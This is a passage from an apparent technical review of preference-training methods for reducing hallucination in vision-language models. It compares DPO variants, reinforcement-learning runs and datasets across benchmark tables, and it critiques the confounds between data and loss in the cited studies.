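The first formula is $-\log\sigma(u)$ in another form. The other two are standardised versions of IPO and SLiC. IPO's original formula sets the target for the unscaled gap at $1/(2\beta)$, which only changes what a given $\beta$ means. SLiC originally compared plain log-probabilities, with no reference policy, and added a supervised term.

The losses differ in how strongly they push the gap wider, which is the negative of each loss's slope:

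| Gap $u$ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −6 | 0 |

DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, though more and more weakly. SLiC stops once the gap reaches 1, while IPO targets a gap of 1 and narrows it if it grows larger. The difference should matter most for pairs whose responses the model can easily tell apart, because DPO can keep moving the model away from its reference after it has learned the preference.

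Amirloo and colleagues compared the losses on LLaVA 1.6-7B with the full POVID dataset:

| Loss | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| DPO | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| IPO | 87.62 | 3.11 | 82.34 | 43.99 | 69.81 |
| SLiC | 88.28 | 3.15 | 81.99 | 41.51 | 74.32 |

The choice of loss hardly affects results on the two hallucination benchmarks, POPE and MMHal-Bench-V. On LLaVA-Bench, DPO makes the model slightly worse than before training, while IPO and SLiC improve it a little. IPO also stays closest to the untrained model on POPE, MM-Vet and object recall, as one might expect from a loss that narrows the gap between preferred and rejected responses when it grows too large. But SLiC stops widening the gap at the same point, and its results on those three measures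 look more like DPO's, so the shape of the loss explains only part of the pattern.

### Whether the data mattered more than the loss

The same paper's runs with three 5,000-example datasets show how the effect of the loss compares with that of the data. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest score in each set of three runs. The last column leaves out RLHF-V.

| Benchmark | Three losses, POVID data | Three datasets, DPO | POVID and VLFeedback only, DPO |
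|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| MMHal-Bench-V | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 3.7 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| MM-Vet | 3.4 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Object recall | 4.5 | 7.1 | 3.8 |

Scores vary more across datasets than across losses on every measure, about three times as much on LLaVA-Bench and more than five times as much on POPE. This suggests that the choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss, but most of the evidence comes from one dataset, RLHF-V. Without it, scores vary slightly more across losses than across datasets on MMHal-Bench-V, and clearly more on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet.

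The study also tested few settings, and its algorithms varied less than its datasets. DPO, IPO and SLiC are closely related losses that all depend on the gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses, whereas Amirloo and colleagues picked datasets to cover human and synthetic sources, and both ranked and constructed pairs. A wider choice of algorithms might have produced a larger spread. The comparison of losses also used all 17,000 POVID examples, while the comparison of datasets used 5,000 examples from each.

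The most serious limitation is that Amirloo and colleagues compared the losses on only one dataset and one base model. POVID's pairs are clean and easy to separate because GPT-4V was prompted to insert the errors. VLFeedback's ranked pairs contain more doubtful judgements, and the losses might differ more there. Estimating how the choice of loss interacts with the dataset would require running IPO and SLiC on the other datasets.

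### Online and mixed DPO

In Amirloo and colleagues' online DPO, where LLaVA 1.6-34B judges the model's own new answers, a preference dataset supplies only the images and prompts. Their mixed DPO uses the dataset's own pair half the time and a new pair the other half, choosing at random for each example:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\tilde{y}^+, \tilde{y}^-)
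$$

Here $\tilde{y}^+$ and $\tilde{y}^-$ are the new answers, and $\alpha$ is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The researchers ran all three methods on LLaVA 1.6-7B with two datasets:

| Dataset | Method | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | DPO | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| POVID | Online DPO | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 | 68.45 |
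| POVID | Mixed DPO | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 | 74.53 |
| RLHF-V | DPO | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V | Online DPO | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 | 68.13 |
| RLHF-V | Mixed DPO | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 41.10 | 67.82 |

The ranking of the training methods depends on the dataset. With POVID, ordinary DPO is better on POPE and MMHal-Bench-V, online DPO is better on LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet, and mixed DPO keeps most of both advantages. With RLHF-V, online DPO beats or equals ordinary DPO on all five measures, and mixing in the dataset's own pairs brings no clear benefit. A paper that tested only one of these datasets could have recommended either mixed or online DPO, depending on the dataset, with apparently good evidence.

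The choice of dataset also matters less under online DPO. Under ordinary DPO, the POVID model scores 8.1 points higher than the RLHF-V model on LLaVA-Bench and 4.2 points higher on POPE. Under online DPO, these gaps shrink to 3.0 and 1.1 points. The two online runs do not use the datasets' answers, so they differ only in their images and prompts. Most of the gap between POVID and RLHF-V under ordinary DPO therefore seems to come from the answers rather than the prompts.

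Replacing the 34B judge with LLaVA 1.6-7B lowered the scores of online DPO on POVID prompts from 2.94 to 2.72 on MMHal-Bench-V and from 43.26 to 40.73 on MM-Vet. The smaller judge's choices also matched the labels in existing datasets less often, with 79 per cent agreement on VLFeedback pairs against 91 per cent for the larger judge. Online DPO's result thus reflects a new source of answers and an outside judge as well as the timing of the updates. Isolating the timing would require collecting answers from the base model once, having the same 34B model judge them, and training on those fixed pairs with ordinary DPO.

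### PPO and RLOO, which use two datasets

Reinforcement learning has two data factors. The reward data, $d_R$, is used to train the reward model to recognise better answers, so changing it changes what training rewards. The prompt data, $d_P$, supplies the images and prompts that the policy responds to during training. The score therefore becomes $Y(b, d_R, d_P, a)$ instead of $Y(b,d,a)$. DPO usually takes both kinds of data from a single dataset.

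Amirloo and colleagues first tested whether a reward model trained on one dataset could pick the preferred answer in another, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Reward data | Model trained as the judge | Correct on POVID (%) | Correct on RLHF-V (%) | Correct on VLFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 99 | 24 | 56 |
| POVID | LLaVA 1.6-7B | 99 | 34 | 59 |
| RLHF-V | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 12 | 86 | 52 |
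| VLFeedback | LLaVA 1.5-7B | 61 | 54 | 81 |
| VLFeedback | LLaVA 1.6-7B | 76 | 53 | 82 |

The reward model trained on RLHF-V chose the wrong answer in 88 per cent of POVID pairs, far worse than guessing. This is probably because RLHF-V creates the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, while POVID does the reverse. A reward model that learned to recognise editing would score well on the dataset it was trained on and choose the wrong answers on the other. Training LLaVA 1.6-7B on both datasets raised its accuracy on RLHF-V from 34 to 68 per cent with almost no loss on POVID, which fits this explanation.

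The researchers then trained LLaVA 1.6-7B with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average for the others:

$$
A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r(x, y_j)
$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Amirloo and colleagues used $k = 4$ answers. All their runs took images and prompts from POVID, and only the reward data varied. Both algorithms trained normally with the VLFeedback reward model, but with the POVID reward model they became unstable and the model's answers collapsed. The DPO rows below, from the earlier dataset experiment, show the results when each full dataset supplies the answers directly.

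| Training | Reward data | Prompts | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| PPO | VLFeedback | POVID | 87.54 | 3.09 | 80.17 | 40.51 | 67.19 |
| RLOO | VLFeedback | POVID | 87.17 | 2.72 | 78.72 | 42.25 | 64.57 |
| DPO | | POVID | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
| DPO | | VLFeedback | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.67 |

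The collapse is good evidence that the reward data can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all, because the prompts and algorithms stayed the same. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that VLFeedback's size and variety helped, and that its ranked answers are more like those a policy produces. POVID worked as training data for DPO but failed as reward data, so a dataset's value under one algorithm is a poor guide to its value under another.

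Amirloo and colleagues also observe that the PPO and RLOO results follow the prompts more than the reward data. On POPE and LLaVA-Bench, these results resemble DPO on POVID and show neither the large fall nor the large rise that DPO on VLFeedback produced. But on LLaVA-Bench the PPO model is even closer to the untrained model, so its answers there may have changed very little. Object recall doesn't fit the observation, since it rises sharply under DPO on POVID but falls slightly under PPO, as it does under DPO on VLFeedback. A PPO run with VLFeedback for both the reward data and the prompts would help settle whether the prompts matter more.

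PPO did better than RLOO on four of the five measures, but the runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. Neither algorithm reliably beat DPO. Runs that earned higher rewards did not score better on the benchmarks, and a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model improved the results. Both findings suggest that the reward model was a weak guide to what the benchmarks measure.

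With these four methods included, LLaVA-Bench scores across the seven ways of training on POVID's prompts differ by about 4 points, still well below the 11-point spread between the small datasets. MMHal-Bench-V scores differ by 0.43, almost exactly the spread between datasets, while object recall differs by 10 points, more than it does between datasets. However, each of the four added methods also introduced new answers and a judge or reward model, so the wider spread is not due to the algorithms alone.

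### mDPO and the test without images

When DPO is applied to images as well as text, a model can learn to prefer the chosen answer from its wording and ignore the image. Some losses address this problem, and mDPO is one of the best known. Fei Wang, Wenxuan Zhou and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024, first trained a small VLM with standard DPO on preference data from Silkie, once with the images and, as a negative control, once with all images removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, so the images had contributed little to what the model learned from DPO.

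mDPO therefore adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. With $v$ for the original image, $v'$ for a damaged copy, and $h(y^+; v)$ for the chosen answer's log-ratio given a particular image, the extra term is

$$
-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y^+; v) - h(y^+; v')\big]\Big)
$$

Both halves contain the same words, so the model can lower this term only by making the answer more probable with the intact image than with the damaged one. The full loss also includes ordinary DPO and a term that discourages lowering the chosen answer's probability.

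Zou and colleagues' results give mDPO a ten-point advantage over plain DPO on AMBER with LLaVA-1.5-7B. A rerun on other data found a much smaller one. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, trained both methods on the RLAIF-V dataset:

| Base model | Loss | AMBER hallucination rate (%) | Object HalBench, responses (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) |
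|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 23.4 | 32.0 | 38 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 22.4 | 35.3 | 42 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO | 19.9 | 25.8 | 35 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | mDPO | 18.1 | 30.3 | 30 |

mDPO's advantage on AMBER falls to between one and two points, and on Object HalBench it does worse than plain DPO with both models. One possible reason is the data. RLAIF-V's two answers come from the same model and have similar style and length, so wording may reveal less about which is correct, and plain DPO may already have to use the image. Another is that Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran mDPO with its default settings, which may not suit RLAIF-V. Removing the images from RLAIF-V and repeating the DPO run would test the first explanation.

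V-DPO, another loss designed for images, gives extra weight to predictions that depend on the picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with V-DPO on RLHF-V's 5,700 examples has a published AMBER hallucination rate of 27.3 per cent. In their work on UE-DPO, Zhang, Mao and colleagues obtained 22.9 per cent with plain DPO on the same examples. A plain baseline can therefore score better than a specialised method, but these two figures come from different training runs by different teams, so they don't show that V-DPO is worse than DPO.

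### One new loss on two released datasets

Zhang, Mao and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with each of two losses, plain DPO and UE-DPO, on each of two datasets, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V. Other researchers had built both datasets.

UE-DPO decides which tokens need more weight by adding noise to the image and checking how the model's score for each token changes. A token whose score hardly changes may be a harmless function word, or it may name something the model failed to recognize. UE-DPO assumes the model failed to recognize something if, even with the clear image, the model scores its top prediction from the noisy image above the actual token. In chosen answers, UE-DPO gives these doubtful tokens a weight of up to 1.3 for this model. In rejected answers, it gives doubtful tokens that do depend on the image a weight as low as 0.7.

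The table gives hallucination rates in per cent:

| Loss | AMBER, RLHF-V data | AMBER, RLAIF-V data | MMHal-Bench, RLHF-V data | MMHal-Bench, RLAIF-V data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.9 | 13.4 | 60 | 38 |
| UE-DPO | 17.4 | 12.5 | 48 | 37 |
| Reduction from the new loss | 5.5 | 0.9 | 12 | 1 |

On AMBER, the main effect of the loss is a reduction of 3.2 points and that of the data is a reduction of 7.2. On MMHal-Bench, the reductions are 6.5 and 16.5 points. Plain DPO on RLAIF-V also beats UE-DPO on RLHF-V on both benchmarks. These results suggest more strongly than Amirloo and colleagues' separate comparisons that the data matter more than the loss, because every combination of the two was run. But RLAIF-V is nearly three times as large as RLHF-V, and because training ran for two epochs on each, it also involved nearly three times as many updates on RLAIF-V.

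The interaction between algorithm and data matters as much as their separate effects. UE-DPO removes 24 per cent of the remaining AMBER hallucinations with RLHF-V data but only 7 per cent with RLAIF-V data. Because these figures are proportions of the remaining errors, the smaller number left with RLAIF-V can't fully explain the difference. The model may already learn from RLAIF-V much of what the reweighting was meant to add. The reweighting strength also appears to have been chosen on RLHF-V, which could put UE-DPO at a disadvantage on RLAIF-V.

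A further ablation shows that UE-DPO's gain comes mainly from changing the weights in the chosen answers. On RLHF-V, this change alone lowers the AMBER rate to 17.1 per cent, about the same as the full method. Changing the weights only in the rejected answers lowers it to 21.7 per cent, and on RLAIF-V this is slightly worse than plain DPO.

### Adjusting DPO for each pair

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DAMA*, also took RLAIF-V's released data and changed only how the model learns from it. They argue that with a fixed $\beta$, DPO overfits pairs that are easy to tell apart and learns too little from difficult ones. DAMA multiplies $\beta$ by two factors:

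$$
\beta_{\text{DAMA}} = \beta \cdot \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar{\delta})} \cdot \alpha_M
$$

For the first factor, a language model splits both answers into short sentences, and CLIP measures how well each sentence matches the image. A softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one. $\delta$ is the chosen answer's total share minus the rejected answer's, and $\bar{\delta}$ is its average over the dataset. A large $\delta$ marks an easy pair, which gets a larger $\beta$ to keep the model closer to the reference model. The second factor, $\alpha_M$, rises when the model separates chosen from rejected answers in a batch more widely than usual. DAMA also leaves pairs with unusual gaps out of each batch.

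| Base model | Training | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 52.2 | 63.5 | 73.9 | 31.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 21.7 | 57.0 | 75.5 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DAMA | 9.1 | 41.0 | 83.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 50.0 | 56.0 | 71.2 | 36.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO | 15.5 | 48.0 | 78.5 | 35.4 |
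| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DAMA | 10.9 | 43.0 | 84.3 | 36.4 |

DAMA beats plain DPO on every measure with both models, so the training method can matter even when the dataset is fixed. How much of the total gain it accounts for depends on the benchmark. For the 7B model, plain DPO achieves 71 per cent of DAMA's reduction on Object HalBench, but only 17 per cent of its rise in AMBER accuracy. DAMA's advantage over DPO on Object HalBench also shrinks from 12.6 points with the 7B model to 4.6 with the 13B model.

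Two features of DAMA make it harder to separate the algorithm's effect from the data's. The first is its filter, which removes pairs from a batch and so changes what the model learns from. The filter seems to contribute little. With the second factor alone, the 7B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench is 13.3 per cent without the filter and 12.0 per cent with it. The second feature is the use of CLIP, which adds new information about each pair, much as a judge would. Using that information alone lowers the rate from 21.7 to 17.5 per cent, a smaller reduction than the second factor brings.

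The difficulty score may also partly measure length. If every sentence matched the image equally well, a chosen answer of six sentences and a rejected answer of four would still give $\delta = 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, and DAMA would treat the pair as easier than one with answers of equal length. The answers in RLAIF-V are similar in length, which limits this problem, but it could matter on other datasets.

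Comparisons between these papers are much less reliable than comparisons within them. Plain DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B with RLAIF-V data gives an AMBER hallucination rate of 13.4 per cent in the UE-DPO paper and 23.4 per cent in Zhang, Tang and colleagues' paper, where the learning rate was 20 times lower. This 10-point gap is larger than UE-DPO's advantage over DPO on either dataset.

### When a paper introduces new data and a new loss together

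Zhang, Tang and colleagues ran DPO and mDPO as baselines for their own combination of a dataset, RLAIF-V-Bias, and a loss, noise-aware preference optimization (NaPO). The dataset keeps RLAIF-V's pairs and adds two rejected answers for each chosen one. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote one with the image hidden and the other with the question hidden. Some of these added answers are correct anyway. For example, the model may correctly guess that a bear is brown, and training would then penalise a good answer.

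NaPO is meant to limit the damage from such pairs. Its loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1}{q}\Big(1 - \sigma(u)^q\Big), \qquad 0 < q \le 1
$$

As $q$ approaches zero, the NaPO loss becomes the DPO loss. NaPO's push on the gap is DPO's push multiplied by $\sigma(u)^q$. For a pair that the model ranks badly wrong, with $u = -3$, DPO's push is 0.95 and NaPO's with $q = 1$ is only 0.045. DPO weights such pairs heavily on the assumption that the model is wrong, while NaPO gives them less weight because the label may be wrong instead. The value of $q$ is adjusted during training and raised when the gap is small. The full method applies DPO to the original pairs and NaPO to the added ones, and changing weights balance the three kinds of pair.

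The ablations and appendix come close to a crossed design for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two columns are scores on VLind-Bench, which tests whether a model relies on common sense or language habits instead of the image. Higher scores are better.

| Data | Loss | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Commonsense bias score | Language prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | DPO | 32.0 | 39.4 | 25.4 |
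| RLAIF-V | NaPO | 26.7 | 48.3 | 22.3 |
| RLAIF-V-Bias | DPO | 29.0 | 43.4 | 32.2 |
| RLAIF-V-Bias | NaPO on all pairs, without changing weights | 27.3 | 54.0 | 47.8 |
| RLAIF-V-Bias | Full package | 25.7 | 58.9 | 44.0 |

For hallucination, the loss seems to explain most of the gain. NaPO and the new data together lower the Object HalBench rate by 6.3 points, and NaPO with the old data lowers it by 5.3. The language prior score, however, falls by 3.1 points with NaPO alone and rises by 6.8 with the new data alone. With both, it rises by 22.4. Most of that improvement comes from the interaction between the data and the loss, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

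The ablation only approximately separates the effect of the new data from that of the training method, because it is unclear whether the DPO run on the new data kept the changing weights. This matters because the weights can help or harm: removing them from the full package raises the Object HalBench hallucination rate from 25.7 to 27.7 per cent, but adding them when NaPO handles all the pairs raises it from 27.3 to 36.7 per cent, which is worse than plain DPO on the original data.

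The new dataset also has three times as many pairs. To control for this, Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained each batch on just one randomly chosen kind of pair. They compared this run with DPO on RLAIF-V and concluded that their data are better at equal size. But the run still used NaPO for the added pairs, so the loss differed as well. Compared with NaPO on RLAIF-V, the equal-sized mixture has a much better language prior score (40.9 against 22.3) but a slightly higher hallucination rate on Object HalBench (28.3 per cent against 26.7).

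## When data and base model cannot be varied separately

What a model has to learn from a preference dataset depends on how probable the dataset's answers already are under that model. This differs between base models even when the file is the same, though researchers who compare them often treat the dataset as fixed. For example, a question might ask for the gender of a motorcycle's rider when nobody is on the motorcycle. One base model might reply one time in five that there is no rider, so training only has to make that answer more common. Another might accept the false premise almost every time, so training has to raise the probability of an answer the model hardly ever gives.

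In the notation $Y(b,d,a)$, a researcher can change the base model $b$ while keeping the file $d$ fixed, but this also changes how far the file's answers are from those the model would generate. Generating new answers from each model keeps that distance small, but then the models train on different files.

### What counts as on-policy

Yang and colleagues built OPA-DPO on the idea that this distance largely decides whether DPO works. They call an answer $y$ to an input $x$ on-policy if

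$$
\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) > \epsilon
$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold, and off-policy if its probability is low or near zero. The reference policy stays frozen during DPO, so under this definition an answer keeps its status throughout training. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, use the usual definition from reinforcement learning, in which data are on-policy only if the current model generated them. Answers sampled before training can then become off-policy as the model changes.

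A threshold on the probability of a whole answer is hard to apply, because that probability shrinks with every token. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *OViP* that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave its own answers an average log-probability of −0.90 per token. It gave −1.23 to the rejected answers in OPA-DPO's dataset, which they treated as out of distribution. At those averages, one of the model's own answers has a probability of about $10^{-39}$ if it is 100 tokens long, while a 20-token answer from the dataset has a probability of about $10^{-11}$. Any threshold low enough to admit the model's long answer would also admit the short one from the dataset.

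Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length and leaves only a difference of degree, between typical token probabilities of 0.41 and 0.29. Part of that difference may come from the sampling temperature. Yang and colleagues had the base model write OPA-DPO's rejected answers at a temperature of 1, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled at 0.2, which favours the most probable tokens. If LLaVA 1.5 wrote both sets, as seems likely, the answers that Liu, Wang and colleagues count as out of distribution would count as on-policy for Yang and colleagues.

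### The argument from KL divergence

The argument starts from the KL divergence that DPO's underlying objective penalises:

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
$$

If the trained policy gives an answer a fixed positive probability while the reference gives it a probability approaching zero, that answer's term in the sum grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can never learn a strictly off-policy chosen answer, because the best policy under this objective would never produce it.

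They also describe how this happens during training. At the first step, every pair's gradient has a weight of $0.5\beta$. The update raises the chosen answer's log-ratio $h(y^+)$, which shrinks the weight. The weight can approach zero before the answer is probable enough for the model to generate.

The formal argument proves less than this, because a language model gives every possible token some probability, which keeps the divergence finite. Suppose the reference gives an answer a probability of $e^{-100}$. Raising it to 1 per cent adds about $0.01 \times (100 - 4.6) \approx 0.95$ to the divergence, a penalty of about 0.1 units of reward with $\beta = 0.1$. Raising it to 50 per cent brings a penalty of about 5 units. The penalty for learning an unlikely answer is large, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

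The shrinking weight is a more realistic obstacle. Raising the log-probability of a 100-token answer from −1.23 to −0.90 per token requires $h(y^+) = 33$. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor multiplying $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.04, so learning slows but continues. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor falls below one ten-millionth. Whether DPO can learn an unlikely answer therefore depends on $\beta$ as well as on the data.

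DPO training may also fail to reach the best policy under its objective. Minimising the loss leads to that policy only if the data show how often people prefer each answer over the others, but a real dataset usually contains each pair once, with one label. The loss for such a pair, $\log(1+e^{-u})$, keeps falling as the gap $u$ grows, so it has no minimum at any finite gap. The final model therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. The loss also does not directly constrain answers outside the dataset.

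Yang and colleagues support their argument with measurements on 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. In the 7B model, preference training alone hardly changed the probability of these answers, and the model's average divergence from the base was 0.039 per token, compared with 0.276 after supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers. But they ran the fine-tuning at a peak learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and OPA-DPO's preference step at $10^{-6}$. If the preference-only run also used $10^{-6}$, the twentyfold difference in learning rate could explain much of the contrast.

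Yu, Xu and colleagues make a related argument about single tokens. Suppose the model's favourite next token is wrong, a second token would be correct, and the training answer uses a third. They claim that a training step never narrows the gap between the wrong token and the unused correct one, but under their own update formula it can. If the three tokens start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order, a step of size 1 leads to 0.46, 0.32 and 0.23, so the gap roughly halves. The wrong token does stay ahead of the unused correct one, and their conclusion needs only that part of the claim. However, the proof covers only supervised training of the output layer. It leaves out DPO's push against the rejected answer, which acts directly on the model's own mistake if the model wrote that answer.

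### Injected errors, corrected errors and self-generated pairs

Yang and colleagues use the on-policy idea to sort earlier methods by who wrote the answers:

| Class | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Examples | Expected weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | Existing correct answer | The same answer with errors added | POVID, HALVA | The model would not make these errors itself |
| Corrected errors | A model's answer after correction | The answer before correction | RLHF-V, HA-DPO, HSA-DPO | The correction may be off-policy |
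| Self-generated pairs | The model's better answer | The model's worse answer | RLAIF-V | Both answers may contain the same error |

The classes apply to a dataset and base model together. POVID's chosen answers are familiar to LLaVA 1.5 but may be off-policy for a Qwen model. RLAIF-V's released pairs are self-generated only for the model that generated them, so when someone trains Qwen on them, both answers in each pair come from another model.

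Yang and colleagues rank self-generated pairs first, but that class contains only RLAIF-V, so the ranking is confounded in the same way as RLAIF-V's lead over POVID. Scores also vary widely within a class. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the comparison lists AMBER hallucination rates of 13.4 per cent for HSA-DPO and 25.1 per cent for RLHF-V, though both learn from corrected errors. HSA-DPO's rate is only 0.6 points above OPA-DPO's, even though HSA-DPO has no step to make its corrections on-policy.

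Even a single system's gain over its base model is uncertain. On AMBER, Yang and colleagues measured 34.3 per cent for POVID (lower is better), while Yu, Xu and colleagues list 28.6. Both give 34.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B before preference training, so POVID is about the same as its base model in the first comparison and clearly better in the second.

### How OPA-DPO changes the model to suit the data

OPA-DPO keeps the expert corrections but first trains the model to find them probable. Yang and colleagues apply four steps to their 4,800 RLAIF-V examples, whose preferred answers serve as the ground truth:

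1. The base model writes an answer to each image and prompt.
2. GPT-4V compares this answer with the image and the ground truth. It scores each sentence from 1 to 4, labels the type of error and changes as little as possible to correct it.
3. SFT trains the model for two epochs on both the ground-truth answers and the corrected ones. It uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights.
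4. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference policy. The ground-truth and corrected answers are the chosen ones, and the base model's original answer is the rejected one. This step runs for four epochs.

The preference step extends the DPO loss by using GPT-4V's scores in weighting sentences and adding mDPO's two extra terms. Without the term that compares images, 15.7 per cent of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions ended in endless repetition, compared with 0.6 per cent with the full loss.

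Step 3 replaces the base model $b$ with one closer to the preference data. The rejected answers still come from the model before fine-tuning, however, so this step may make them slightly less on-policy.

### A two-by-two table from the ablation

Yang and colleagues report results for each step alone and for both together, though in separate parts of the paper. Combining them gives a crossed design. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AMBER hallucination rates in per cent are:

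| | No preference step | Preference step | Reduction from the preference step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT step | 34.7 | 22.6 | 12.1 points (35%) |
| SFT step | 23.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 points (50%) |

If the SFT step made the pairs much easier to learn from, the preference step should achieve more after it. In points, it achieves slightly less:

$$
(23.2 - 11.6) - (34.7 - 22.6) = -0.5
$$

The SFT step alone removes 11.5 points, the preference step alone removes 12.1, and the two together remove 23.1. The interaction is half a point, so the effects are almost additive. On this scale, the table does not support the claim that the model learns little from off-policy pairs until SFT has made them on-policy.

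The same numbers do support an interaction if the effect is measured as a share of the remaining errors. The preference step removes 35 per cent of the hallucinating descriptions without the SFT step and 50 per cent after it. Neither scale is simply correct, so anyone claiming an interaction needs to state which one they used.

The conclusion also changes with the benchmark and the size of the model. The Object HalBench rows use the share of responses with a hallucinated object:

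| Model and benchmark | Neither step | SFT only | Preference only | Both | Preference effect without SFT | Preference effect after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AMBER | 34.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 11.6 | 12.1 points (35%) | 11.6 points (50%) |
| 13B, AMBER | 31.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 4.3 points (14%) | 8.6 points (40%) |
| 7B, Object HalBench | 55.7 | 28.0 | 23.0 | 13.0 | 32.7 points (59%) | 15.0 points (54%) |
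| 13B, Object HalBench | 51.0 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 16.3 | 18.3 points (36%) | 15.0 points (48%) |

The 13B model's results on AMBER fit Yang and colleagues' account well, since the preference step's effect doubles in points and nearly triples as a share. The 7B model's results on Object HalBench contradict it on both scales. The effects there could not have been additive, because their sum, 60.3 points, exceeds the starting rate of 55.7. The 13B model's results on Object HalBench are mixed, since the effect is smaller in points but larger as a share.

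Even the favourable 13B result depends on an oddly high AMBER rate of 27.5 per cent for the model trained without the SFT step. The same model trained on half the data, 2,400 examples, had a rate of 25.6 per cent, and using that value instead would cut the interaction from 4.3 points to 2.4. The 7B and 13B models also trained on different pairs, because each wrote its own answers in step 1, so the rows differ in more than model size.

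The preference-only results rule out a literal reading of the KL argument. On Object HalBench, the 7B model's hallucination rate fell from 55.7 to 23.0 per cent even though the corrections were supposedly out of reach. The model may have learned mainly from the rejected answers, which it had written itself, and become less likely to repeat their errors. This would explain both the fall and the nearly unchanged probability of the corrected answers.

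### What else the SFT step changes

The SFT step makes the chosen answers more probable, but it also teaches the model correct descriptions and adds about 75 updates at a high learning rate. This step alone lowers the 7B model's AMBER rate by a third. A better result after both steps could therefore come from a better starting model, more training or more probable chosen answers.

The lower hallucination rate comes with more omissions. On AMBER, the share of real objects that the 7B model mentions falls from 51.6 to 47.9 per cent after both steps. The drop comes from the preference step, which lowers coverage to 48.0 by itself, whereas the SFT step alone raises it to 52.8. Omission doesn't explain the whole gain, because the proportion of mentioned objects that are hallucinated also falls, from 7.7 to 2.2 per cent.

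Liu, Wang and colleagues retested the released 7B model and found coverage of 45.2 per cent, against 50.0 for the base model. They also gave OPA-DPO a score of −5.6 on their overall index of hallucination reduction, where zero means no change. That score depends heavily on how they built the index, which divides each method's gain on a benchmark by the gain of their own model, OViP, after two epochs. The formula always gives two-epoch OViP a score of 10. On Object HalBench, OPA-DPO loses 9.1 points on a measure that combines accuracy and coverage, while OViP gains only 1.8. Dividing by that small gain makes the loss outweigh OPA-DPO's gains on three other benchmarks. The separate coverage and accuracy figures are better evidence of the trade-off than the index.

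A control for the SFT step would keep the amount of supervised training and the correctness of its answers the same, while changing whether those answers match the preference pairs. Researchers could prepare each corrected answer in two wordings, P and Q, that state the same facts. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on P and another on Q, then run the preference step on each copy with chosen answers from P and, separately, from Q. The rejected answers would be the same in all four runs. With $Y_{PQ}$ for the hallucination rate after SFT on P and preference training on Q, the benefit of matching is

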